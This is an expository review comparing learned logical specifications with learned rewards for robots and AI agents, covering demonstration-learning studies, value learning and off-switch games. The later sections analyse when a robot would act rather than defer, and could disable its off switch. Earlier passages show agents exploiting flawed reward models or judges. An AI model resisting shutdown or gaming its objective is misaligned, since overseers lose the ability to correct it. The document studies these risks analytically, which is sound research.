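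Translating people's instructions into logic doesn't solve this problem. If someone says "don't scuff the walls" and there is no proposition for scuffs, a language model has to substitute something else, such as "never touch a wall". A robot that obeyed this couldn't dust the walls. Language can still narrow the search. Correct hints reduced the number of questions in Roy and Huang's experiments by up to 16 per cent, although the teacher was a program, not a person.

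A reward function with handpicked features has the same limitation, since it can't penalise water without a feature that detects it. A neural reward model can learn its own features from text or images, so nobody has to list them beforehand. But it may learn the wrong ones, such as the length of a response, and it doesn't give people a list to check.

Neural reward models can also use much more data. Aouad and colleagues trained theirs on up to 300,000 comparisons, whereas the largest tasks in BOLT's benchmark have 200 traces, with every step already reduced to a few yes-or-no facts. The tasks differ, since a formula learner usually has to fit every label and a reward model only has to keep its average error low. Still, developers can already train a reward model for objectives that depend on the meaning of ordinary text, while a formula learner would first need someone to decide which facts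 to extract.

Designers can combine the approaches. For example, they can train a neural classifier to detect wet floors and then learn a formula that uses its output. This works for hazards that are hard to define but easy to recognise, though someone still has to realise that the hazard matters.

### Training an agent to satisfy the formula

An agent with the right formula still has to learn to satisfy it, and the memory the formula requires makes this harder. The automaton for visiting ten places in any order has 1,024 states, so on an 8-by-8 map an agent has to learn what to do in 65,536 combinations of tile and automaton state. A reward machine for the same task would need the same memory.

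Success may also be too rare to learn from. If a task has four stages and an untrained agent completes each one 10 per cent of the time, it finishes the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts. An agent that gets a reward only at the end learns almost nothing from the other 9,999 attempts.

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, use the automaton to give the agent more guidance. For each automaton state, their software works out which subgoals would make progress and which conditions must hold to avoid failure. The agent learns about the two separately:

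- **Subgoals.** If the agent aims for a charger but ends up at a shelf, it also learns from the attempt as if the shelf had been its goal. Failed attempts therefore still teach it how to reach places.
- **Safety.** The agent predicts whether the worst moment still to come will be unsafe, and chooses the most promising action among those it considers safe. Designers don't have to set a penalty that weighs lava against charging.

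The method outperformed earlier ones on a range of simulated control tasks, and the researchers also used it to control a robot arm in a cluttered cabinet. The method doesn't cover every LTL formula; it can handle "always eventually", as in a patrol, but not "eventually always", as in a pendulum that must swing upright and stay there. The safety guarantee applies only to an agent that has learned the best policy, so a partly trained agent can still break the rules. Designers also have to supply the propositions for the subgoals.

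Sometimes a formula makes learning difficult because it leaves out useful detail. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must pass through a middle region on its way to a goal. Part of that region is a trap it can't escape. The formula doesn't mention the trap, so a robot that enters it has completed the first stage but can never reach the goal.

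The AutoSpec program finds stages at which the agent succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, then tries four changes in turn: narrowing the target and safe regions, adding a waypoint, removing starting points from which the agent failed, and adding another route through existing waypoints. It keeps the first change that raises the success rate above the threshold. Every trace that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the original, so the changes can't create new loopholes.

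AutoSpec's refinements can make an existing loophole more important, however. When AutoSpec narrows a target, it keeps the part around the states that the agent managed to reach. Suppose the original formula counts both the charger and the floor beside it as "at the charger", and the agent has only ever reached the floor. The narrower target may then leave out the charger itself. The proof that meeting the refined specification also meets the original would still hold, because the original formula accepted the floor too.

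### Rules that never end

Better training methods can't remove the obstacle that arises when a rule applies forever. As with Littman and colleagues' formula "always good", a tiny chance of failure at each step makes eventual failure certain. Suppose a robot must never fall and can patrol either of two endless routes. One is perfectly safe, but on the other the robot has a one in 100 million chance of falling at each step, so it will eventually fall.

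If the robot practises for a million steps on each route, there is a 99 per cent chance that it never falls, in which case it can only guess which route is safe. More practice would help with these two routes, but the probability of falling on another route could be even smaller. So no fixed amount of practice can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every environment.

An algorithm can still be guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, with no limit on how long this takes. Shao considers existing algorithms with such guarantees impractical because they need so much experience and it is unclear how to choose the settings on which the guarantees depend. Shao's own algorithm needs less experience, but the tests cover only three simulated environments, including Frozen Lake.

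A time limit removes the obstacle, as it did for "always good". A million practice steps would almost certainly include a fall if the chance of falling were above one in 200,000 per step. Any smaller chance adds up to at most 0.05 per cent over 100 steps.

Discounted rewards also avoid the obstacle, but average rewards over an endless trace don't, because their value can jump between never failing and failing very rarely, as it can with LTL.

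## Experiments that compare the two directly

A direct comparison would give a specification learner and a reward learner the same demonstrations, train an agent on each result, and count how often each agent breaks the intended rule. Four studies below report an advantage for logic, but only one comes close to this design. In two others, people wrote the formulas by hand, and the fourth compared a formula learner only with another formula learner.

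### Learning hidden rules for robots

Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, ran the closest test. Their method, inverse logic-constraint learning, starts from a numerical task reward that the researchers supply, and learns a formula that limits how the agent may earn it:

1. A genetic algorithm looks for a short formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many as possible of the agent's earlier traces violate.
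2. The agent learns to earn as much task reward as it can while satisfying that formula.
3. Its new traces join the collection, and the search begins again.

An agent that doesn't know the rule will usually earn reward in ways that the demonstrators avoided. Its traces therefore serve as examples of unacceptable behaviour, so nobody has to demonstrate it. After a few rounds, the method returns the formula under which the agent acts most like the demonstrators.

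The researchers wrote a hidden rule for each of four simulated tasks, then changed the environment after learning.

| Task | Hidden rule | Demonstrations | Change for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | Larger area, different regions |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, then green, then blue | 20 | Larger area, different regions |
| Wiping | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | Wavy surface |
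| Peg insertion | Keep the peg in contact with the hole once it tilts far enough, and with the gripper until it is fully in | 100 | Hole tilted by 45 or 90 degrees, instead of at most 10 |

The researchers also supplied the measurements, such as the distance to the nearest red region. The learner set the thresholds that turned these measurements into propositions, so it learned part of the vocabulary as well as the formula.

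Cho and colleagues compared ILCL with five other methods. Three of these methods learned numerical constraints, which assign a cost to each state and action regardless of what came before. The other two, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, were hierarchical forms of IRL, which divide behaviour into stages. Every method received the same features for learning the constraint, and the IRL methods received extra features for learning the task reward.

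An episode counted as a violation if the agent broke the true rule at any step. In the training environments, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. Its highest rate was 32.5 per cent, on the first navigation task. The researchers describe this rate as 50.4 per cent lower than the best competitor's.

In the changed environments, ILCL again had the lowest violation rates, but it still broke the true rule in 63.3 per cent of episodes on the peg task. The other methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9 per cent of episodes, except for Hier-AIRL on the wiping task, which did better largely because its agent often got stuck at the start and did little work.

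### Wrong rules and disobedient agents

Cho and colleagues give two reasons for the high violation rate on the peg task. First, even a tiny slip counts as a full violation, and most of the slips were small. Second, their training method turns the formula into a penalty, which an agent can accept in exchange for more task reward. The agent may therefore break a rule that the learner inferred correctly.

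To separate these problems, they took one learned formula for each task and examined 1,000 traces that fully satisfied it. The share that broke the true rule was 1.3 per cent for the first navigation task, 18.5 per cent for the second, 0 for wiping and 11.2 per cent for the peg task. The gap between 11.2 and 63.3 per cent suggests that most of the peg violations came from agents disobeying the learned rule. However, the 11.2 per cent comes from a single formula, while the 63.3 per cent comes from all five that the method learned for that task.

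The second navigation task shows how a formula can look right and still have loopholes. Leaving out small differences in the thresholds, the two formulas are:

- True rule: ◇( red and ◇( green and ◇ blue ) )
- Learned rule: ( (◇ blue) U green ) U red

Both accept the trace "plain, red, green, blue". But the learned rule also accepts "plain, red, blue, green", because it only requires that blue is still to come at each step before green. It even accepts a robot that starts on red and never moves, because an "until" formula holds immediately if its second part is already true.

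The number of test traces makes the evidence look larger than it is. Each navigation task had 100,000 traces but only ten learned constraints, and the other two tasks had five constraints each. Thousands of traces can accurately measure how well one constraint works, but not how often the learner would find a good one.

### What gave ILCL its advantage

The rule "avoid blue until reaching green" depends on history, so the three numerical-constraint methods couldn't express it, while ILCL's agent had an automaton to record what had already happened. ILCL's advantage over them is therefore good evidence that memory helps, but a reward machine could also have provided that memory.

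The hierarchical IRL methods could represent stages, but they had to learn both the task reward and the rule, while ILCL was given the reward. Cho and colleagues attribute these methods' low task rewards to the difficulty of learning both. None of the five competitors learned a reward machine.

The choice of tasks also favoured ILCL. Each hidden rule was a formula in the logic that ILCL searches, so the search space always contained a correct answer. The experiment didn't test cases where the demonstrators' intention can't be expressed in that logic, or where they care about aspects of performance that the supplied reward doesn't measure.

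### When people write the formulas

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) report in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* that their method outperformed maximum causal entropy IRL. But people wrote the formulas, and the system inferred only a reward.

For a small grid, the formulas required the robot to avoid obstacles, reach the goal, and do so within a time limit. The researchers calculated this limit by searching the map for the shortest route. Software scored each demonstration by its robustness under these formulas. It gave rising rewards to the squares along good demonstrations and negative rewards to the squares where bad ones broke a rule. During training, the software also checked the safety formulas at every step and ended any episode that violated them.

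The table shows how many demonstrations each method used.

| Environment | Causal entropy IRL | Formulas plus demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 grid | 70 | 3 |
| 7-by-7 grid | 150 | 5 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 by 4 | 150 | 4 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 by 8 | 800 | 5 |
| Mountain Car | 10–20 | 2–3 |

The saving is large, but only one method had a written description of the task. The result is useful to people who can write correct formulas, though it provides no evidence about whether a system should learn them.

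The comparison also measured how well each method recovered a known reward, not how often the resulting agents hit obstacles. In the 5-by-5 grid, the known reward was 2 at the goal, 0 on squares to avoid and 1 everywhere else. Even a perfect copy of this reward wouldn't forbid the bad squares. If the agent keeps collecting 2 per step at the goal, without discounting, it gains by crossing one bad square whenever that saves two steps.

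The IRL method couldn't recover a reward for visiting two goals in sequence. The other method found a safe and short route by learning a policy for each leg and joining the policies in order, so the memory was in the planning procedure.

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) followed up with simulated robot arms in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*. They again supplied the formulas, and updated the reward as the agent discovered better behaviour. With five demonstrations per task, the agents succeeded in at least 96 per cent of trials on each of three tasks: reaching a position, placing a cube and opening a door. The paper lists 16 to 100 demonstrations for competing methods.

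Those counts appear to come from earlier papers, so differences in set-up could explain part of the gap. For the door task, the paper's summary lists 16 demonstrations for IRL, but according to its text, the same IRL method used between 4 and 16 and was less stable with 4. The comparison again measured success and the number of demonstrations, so an agent that knocked something over before opening the door would still count as successful.

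### Two formula learners

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* taught a robot the order of mug, coffee machine and goal by learning formulas. The paper argues that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) struggles with tasks of several stages, but its experiments compared the method only with TeLEx, another formula learner.

One experiment compared TeLEx with the new method on a toy problem. Both methods started with the rule that the demonstrator had to visit some region within a time limit, and had to infer where the region was. TeLEx looks for a region that fits the demonstration tightly, and gave different answers on different runs. The new method recovered the correct region by assuming that the demonstrator had taken the shortest path that satisfied the rule. This is evidence for modelling what the demonstrator was trying to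 do, which IRL also does.

The researchers supplied more information in some of their other tests than in others. They gave a drink-making robot arm approximate positions for the tap button, the cup and the customer, and it learned the order of the steps from two human demonstrations. In another test, a simulated drone had to visit three regions around a building without hitting the building. There the learner had to infer the positions of the regions and the building, as well as the formula and numerical weights for path length and angular acceleration.

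With one demonstration, the learner misidentified the building as one of the regions to visit, so the drone would have flown to the building and stayed out of a region it was supposed to inspect. With two or more demonstrations, the learner distinguished them correctly, and with four it also recovered the cost weights exactly. The final objective combined a formula with a numerical cost, so this experiment didn't directly compare the two forms either.

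### Whether constraints need their own learner

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary IRL can often do the job of a separate constraint learner. They consider a task with a known reward r and an unknown cost c, where the demonstrators keep the total cost within a limit. Existing methods train an agent to maximise

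r − λc

and adjust three things in nested loops: the agent's policy, the multiplier λ, and the cost function.

Hugessen and colleagues point out that λ is redundant if the learner may scale c freely, because doubling c and halving λ leaves the objective unchanged. The learner can then fix λ at 1. They prove that ordinary IRL solves the whole problem if the reward and the cost are also weighted sums of the same features. They report that their simpler method matches or outperforms earlier ones on a collection of simulated control tasks.

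They also ask whether earlier methods beat IRL because of how they were implemented. For example, those methods estimated future reward and future cost separately, which IRL can also do. A basic implementation of an old method is therefore a weak baseline for any new method, including one that learns formulas.

This work uses numerical, Markovian costs, so it doesn't show that IRL could replace ILCL. A formula can't be scaled by a multiplier, because a violation either happens or doesn't. But a reward machine could subtract a learned penalty whenever its automaton detects a violation, which would extend the same simplification to rules that depend on history.

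A learned penalty that absorbs the multiplier can be too small when the task changes. Suppose demonstrators never cut across a flower bed, and the learner sets the penalty for doing so at 3, on a job where the short cut saves time worth 2. If the short cut saves time worth 5 on the next job, an agent with the fixed penalty will take it. A method that keeps the constraint separate can raise the multiplier λ above 5/3, and the agent will stay off the flower bed.

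This may have helped ILCL in the changed environments, because its agents were retrained in each one and could adjust the multiplier, while the hierarchical IRL methods carried over a learned reward. The protection comes from keeping the constraint separate, which can also be done with numerical costs.

### An experiment that would isolate logical form

To find out whether the logical form itself makes an agent safer, researchers would have to vary the form and the memory independently. That requires four learners:

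| | No memory | Memory from an automaton |
|---|---|---|
| **Any numbers** | Ordinary IRL | Learned reward machine |
| **Pass or fail only** | Rules about single moments, such as "never touch red" | Learned specification |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of memory, and comparing the rows would show the effect of form. None of the studies above included all four learners. ILCL's main comparisons change both memory and form at once, so they can't separate the two effects.

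The two learners with memory should search the same automata, with the same preference for small ones. The specification learner would choose only which states are accepting, while the reward learner could assign any number to each transition. Since those numbers could reproduce a specification, the experiment would test whether restricting the learner to specifications helps when data are limited. Researchers should therefore vary the number of demonstrations.

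Several other conditions would make the comparison fair:

- **Equal help.** Every learner gets the same propositions, the same knowledge of the task reward and the same time for tuning.
- **Mixed objectives.** Some hidden objectives are rules that the learners can express, some are rules outside their concept class, and some involve degrees. Otherwise the choice of tasks may decide the winner.
- **Changed environments for both sides.** The researchers test both learned objectives on new maps, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues didn't do in their lava illustration.
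- **Separate counts of harm and success.** A parked robot breaks few rules, and a reckless one may finish every job. The severity of each violation matters too.
- **Different strengths of optimisation.** A loophole that a half-trained agent never finds may dominate the behaviour of a better one.
- **Many repetitions of the learning itself.** Each repetition needs fresh demonstrations and a new learned objective, because more traces from the same objective don't test the learner again.

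Much of the software for such an experiment already exists. Researchers could keep ILCL's genetic search and automata, and add a version that learns a number for each transition instead of a single pass-or-fail result for the whole trace. If that version broke the hidden rules as rarely as the original in new environments, ILCL's advantage would be due to memory. If it broke them more often, the restriction to pass or fail would explain part of the advantage.

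## What follows for value learning

A robot in someone's home would meet far more situations than anyone could demonstrate, so some researchers want AI systems to learn what people value more generally. The best-known advocate of this approach is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes that a system infer human values from what people do and stay uncertain about them while it acts.

### Value learning as a game

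*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models value learning as a game between a person and a robot. Only the person knows the reward function, but both players receive the reward. The robot always aims to maximize the person's reward, so it can learn that the person wants coffee without wanting coffee itself.

The game also gives the person a reason to teach. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

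Suppose θ, the value of one paperclip, is 0.52. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would then conclude that the person prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each item, the pair is worth 0.04 less, but a robot that recognizes this choice as a signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. A robot using standard IRL would miss the signal, because standard IRL assumes that demonstrators simply do the task well.

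In this game, θ doesn't have to be a number. It could identify a formula, with a reward of 1 at the end of any trace that satisfies the formula, as long as the state includes the automaton's memory. Value learning is therefore compatible with learned specifications, although solving the game would take a lot of computation if the list of formulas were long. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a method that reduces this computation exponentially and also relaxes the assumption that the person is rational.

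### Problems that a formula doesn't solve

The game assumes that people know their own reward function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that they usually aren't aware of all their preferences. Replacing the reward with a formula doesn't help, since few people have a complete formula in mind either.

Steinhardt and Evans write that a learner can be wrong about what people are able to do, what they know, and what they are planning. These mistakes mislead a specification learner too. For example, someone who keeps forgetting their passwords has to keep resetting them. IRL might infer that they want to reset their passwords, and a specification learner might infer the rule "always eventually reset the password".

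Part of the problem arises before the learner starts learning objectives. If a pilot hits back by reflex when someone attacks him, the learner needs to know whether the blow expresses his values. An off-the-shelf program that recognises actions in video will have some answer to this question built in, and the learner can't correct that answer from the video alone.

The available data may suit specifications even less than rewards. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet services tend to have short records of many people rather than long records of a few. Even a long record can leave out the end of a plan. For example, it may show a student reading course notes online but not taking the exam. A learner can estimate a reward for single transitions from short fragments, but it can't learn from them that one thing must happen weeks before another, which is the kind of rule temporal logic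 is supposed to express well.

### Norms learned from behaviour

Arnold and colleagues want robots to be able to give reasons for their actions. When asked why it is standing in a queue, a robot that copied the behaviour can only answer that this is what people do. A better answer would be that it needs a ticket, or that people in a queue wait their turn. They also note that different actions can serve the same norm. One person might help a patient in pain by calling a nurse, and another by holding the patient's hand.

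A learned formula could supply the norm in these cases, but it wouldn't supply the reason for it. For example, "Stay behind the person in front" contains nothing about tickets or fairness.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, compare norm learning with IRL. Their main example is a care robot that should help a patient only while it has the patient's consent. The patient gives or withdraws consent at random moments, and the robot has to remember the latest signal. They ran IRL 500 times on demonstrations of correct behaviour. In every trial, the robot did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of time steps, which is about as good as chance.

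Designers could add the latest signal to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues object for much the same reason that Arnold and colleagues objected to "moral splitting". Kasenberg and colleagues concede that a system could learn the memory and the reward together.

They also tested norm learning on demonstrators that followed no norm and maximised a random reward on a 4-by-4 grid. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that followed the learned norms earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. They argue that norm learning is the better bet because it works tolerably well even if people are maximising rewards, while IRL fails if people are following norms.

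One side of the wager is untested, because the paper reports no attempt to learn the consent norm from the demonstrations. According to the paper, its method could find the norm in principle but would take a long time. The grid result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the best plan on such a small map is often to go to a good square and stay there, which a short formula can describe.

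Their handwritten consent norm also has a flaw. It says that after the patient gives consent, the robot must provide care until the patient withdraws it. Their definition of "until" requires the withdrawal to happen eventually, so the robot violates the norm if a satisfied patient never withdraws consent. This did no harm in the simulation, where the signals kept coming at random, but a robot that could influence the patient would have a reason to provoke a withdrawal.

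### Principles that nobody learns from behaviour

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object to every form of learning ethics from behaviour. People often behave badly, and no description of what they do implies what they ought to do.

In their hybrid, philosophers supply the principles and machine learning supplies the facts. One principle is that your reasons for an action must still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the same. A thief who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test, because if everyone in his position stole, shops would tighten their security and he could no longer get away with it. A system could check that prediction by asking shopkeepers how they would respond. Unlike the IRL system in Arnold and colleagues' shop example, it wouldn't learn to steal by watching thieves.

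This scheme still takes people's values into account, but treats them as facts. In some places, drivers expect others to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap, and they make room, but elsewhere the same move could cause a crash. Kim and colleagues' utility principle requires the action that does the most good among those the other principles allow, so it can permit the move in one place and forbid it in another.

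These principles aren't specifications in the sense of sets of acceptable traces, because whether an action passes can depend on the agent's reasons and on what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and neither appears in the trace. But they share a weakness with yes-or-no formulas in that both can ignore probabilities. Kim and colleagues describe a driver with another car close behind who can avoid a pedestrian only by braking hard. They conclude that braking respects the other driver's autonomy because a rear-end collision isn't certain, even if it is likely. Failing to brake violates the pedestrian's autonomy, so the driver must brake, and the analysis never weighs one risk against the other.

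A defender of value learning can reply that the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game treats behaviour only as evidence of what the person wants, not as right. This avoids confusing what people do with what is right, but it assumes that the robot ought to give people what they want. Kim and colleagues accept that a premise like this would connect facts to duties, and ask what justifies it. If the person in the game wants to steal a watch, the robot gets its highest payoff by helping.

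### Where prohibitions and rewards meet

In Arnold and colleagues' own hybrid, norms limit what the agent may do and a reward function ranks the remaining options. They illustrate it on a 3-by-3 grid with two goals, where a norm forbids the nearer one. An ordinary agent goes to the nearer goal, while an agent with the norm goes to the other. The norms could come from spoken instructions as well as from behaviour.

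Kim and colleagues ask what is left for the reward to learn. If that includes ethical norms, their objection to learning ethics from behaviour still applies. Arnold and colleagues' account of norms suggests that it would include some. Some norms are like taboos, but others are aspirations that people can fulfil to different degrees. Kindness to children, for example, ranges from helping a child who has fallen to finding homes for hundreds of refugee families. A prohibition can't capture this range, so the reward would have to learn it.

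The two parts can also interfere with each other during learning. Suppose demonstrators on the grid walk two steps further to a permitted goal because the nearer one is forbidden. With a discount factor of 0.9, an IRL system that doesn't know about the prohibition will infer that the further goal is worth at least 23 per cent more than the nearer one, because 1/0.9² is about 1.23. If someone later lifts the prohibition, the robot will still walk to the further goal. Designers can prevent this by giving the learner the prohibition before it infers the reward, but this works only if the prohibition is correct.

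The planning methods that Arnold and colleagues build on first maximise the probability of satisfying the norms, and use the reward only to choose among policies that tie. In a random environment exact ties may be rare, so the problem of the car that stays parked can recur. Where the reward does affect the choice, it favours policies that exploit any loophole in the prohibitions, as the preference for short routes did in the earlier example.

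### Acting on several candidate rules

A learner that stays uncertain ends up with several formulas and a probability for each. Suppose it gives formula A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. A trace that satisfies A and C but not B then has a 70 per cent chance of being acceptable. An agent that maximises this chance is maximising a real-valued reward, even though each formula is pass or fail. Unlike many learned rewards, though, this one has a clear meaning.

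Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, describe four ways to choose:

- **Most likely.** Satisfy the single most probable formula.
- **Maximum coverage.** Satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret.** Maximise the total probability of the formulas satisfied. (This is a narrower use of "regret" than the one above.)
- **Chance constrained.** Keep the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches a chosen level, drop the rest, and maximise the total probability satisfied among those kept.

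The table applies them to the example, with a level of 80 per cent for the last, so that it drops rule C.

| Rules the trace satisfies | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Pass | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and C | Pass | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B and C | Fail | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A, B and C | Pass | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |

If some trace satisfies every candidate, all four methods accept it as a best choice, but only maximum coverage and minimum regret rule out traces that violate any candidate. The methods can differ sharply when the candidates conflict. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, two compatible formulas have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, and a third, which conflicts with both, has a probability of 0.8. Maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable formulas, while minimum regret satisfies the probable one.

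Like other pass-or-fail objectives, none of these methods considers how bad a violation would be.

Shah and colleagues tested three of the methods on setting a dinner table with eight objects, three of which had to be placed in a fixed order. The learner had produced 25 candidate formulas from 30 demonstrations. The true formula was only the fourth most probable, and the most probable one left out part of the required order. The table shows the results of 20,000 simulated runs for each method.

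| Method | Formulas used | Automaton states | Runs that broke the true rule | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, 90% | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, 70% | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

Committing to the most probable formula made the robot break the true rule about half the time. Using three formulas nearly eliminated these violations, even though the true formula wasn't one of them. Presumably the three formulas together covered the order that the most probable one left out. This is good evidence against committing early, although it comes from one task and one set of candidates.

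Caution made the robot less flexible. The minimum-regret robot used fewer than a third of the 6,720 correct orders. It also needed about 16 times as many automaton states as the robot with one formula. In the worst case, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of candidate formulas.

### Asking before acting

An uncertain robot may obey a rule that is probably wrong, just because obeying it is safe. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) gives an example with two candidate rules for setting a table. The first, which has probability 0.3, requires a plate and then a bowl. The second, which has probability 0.7, requires only the bowl. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both rules, so the robot always puts out a plate that is probably unnecessary.

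The robot can find out by placing only the bowl and asking whether that is acceptable. Their method chooses the trace whose chance of being acceptable is closest to 50 per cent. In the example with rules A, B and C, a trace that satisfies only A would be ideal, because the answer eliminates either A or both B and C.

In simulations, two demonstrations followed by such questions usually brought the learner closer to the true rule than the same total number of demonstrations did. Learners that saw only demonstrations could become confident in a wrong rule, possibly because repeated demonstrations made an overly strict rule look more probable.

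Shah and colleagues also had 27 people teach a robot to set a table, each with two demonstrations and answers to three questions. The robot then set the table correctly in all three test runs for every participant, even though its most probable formula was wrong for 11 of them. This suggests again that acting on the whole set of candidate formulas can make up for errors in the top one. However, setting a table with five objects is much simpler than learning human values.

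### Accepting correction

Uncertainty can also give a robot a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose a plan and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off, and being switched off has a value of 0.

Suppose the plan satisfies rules A and C from the earlier example, so it has a 70 per cent chance of being acceptable. If an acceptable trace is worth 1 and a violation is worth −1, acting immediately is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 if the person always decides correctly, because they will stop every bad plan.

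If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

0.7(1 − e) − 0.3e = 0.7 − e

The robot therefore prefers to wait if the person is wrong less than 30 per cent of the time. If the plan had a 99 per cent chance of being acceptable, the robot would wait only for someone who was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

A robot that has committed to rule A is certain that its plan is acceptable, so it has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. If the true rule is B and someone tries to stop the robot, it will treat the attempt as a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for a robot that is certain of a person's preferences only if that person is perfectly rational.

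Pass-or-fail scoring removes even an uncertain robot's reason to wait for human judgment. If a violation scores 0 instead of −1, it is no worse than being switched off. Acting immediately and waiting for a perfect judge are then both worth 0.7, so any chance of human error makes acting better. Designers therefore have to decide how much worse a violation is than stopping, the kind of number that specifications were supposed to make unnecessary. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications* does separate the two, scoring a violated formula −1 and a still undecided one 0.

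A pass-or-fail robot may still have reason to ask for advice. If another plan satisfies B, asking which rule is right before it acts raises its chance of success from 70 to 100 per cent. It would accept a correction that helps it finish the task, but not one that ends the task.

A specification made up only of prohibitions gives an agent no reason to resist shutdown, but also no reason to do anything useful. A robot whose only rule is "never touch lava" can satisfy it by staying switched off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires an agent to do its job well while it is running and to neither block nor cause its own shutdown.

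*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that even with the right scoring and a perfectly rational person, a robot can have a reason to disable its off switch if it and the person each see only part of the situation. For example, a robot may know that someone has drained a flooded corridor, while the person doesn't know this and would sensibly stop it from going in.

Sometimes the robot should be reluctant to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. But reluctance is dangerous when the robot is confident for bad reasons. If the intended rule is missing from a formula learner's list of candidates, good evidence against all but one of them can make the learner nearly certain of the one that remains, which is also wrong. A reward learner with the wrong features can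 become overconfident in the same way.

### Rules in ordinary language

Developers also train language models on explicit rules, but these aren't necessarily logical specifications. The criteria in Yang and colleagues' experiments, for instance, were in ordinary language, and another model had to interpret them. A rule such as "never give advice that could injure someone" has no corresponding automaton, so no model checker can determine whether every possible response obeys it.

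Some rules for language models are formal. A program can check whether a response has fewer than 200 words, or whether an agent asked for permission before deleting a file, and it will return the same result every time. But most of what people care about in a response is hard to state formally.

A specification in ordinary language doesn't have to list every proposition in advance, because the judge can interpret "injure" in situations that nobody foresaw. But the judge can be wrong, and training will favour responses that exploit its mistakes, as may have happened in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

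Designers can combine the two kinds of rule by pairing a classifier with a formula. In a medical assistant, a formula could require that whenever a user describes a possible heart attack, the assistant's next message tells them to call an ambulance. A language model would have to recognise the description, and if it missed one, the conversation would pass the check whatever the assistant said next.
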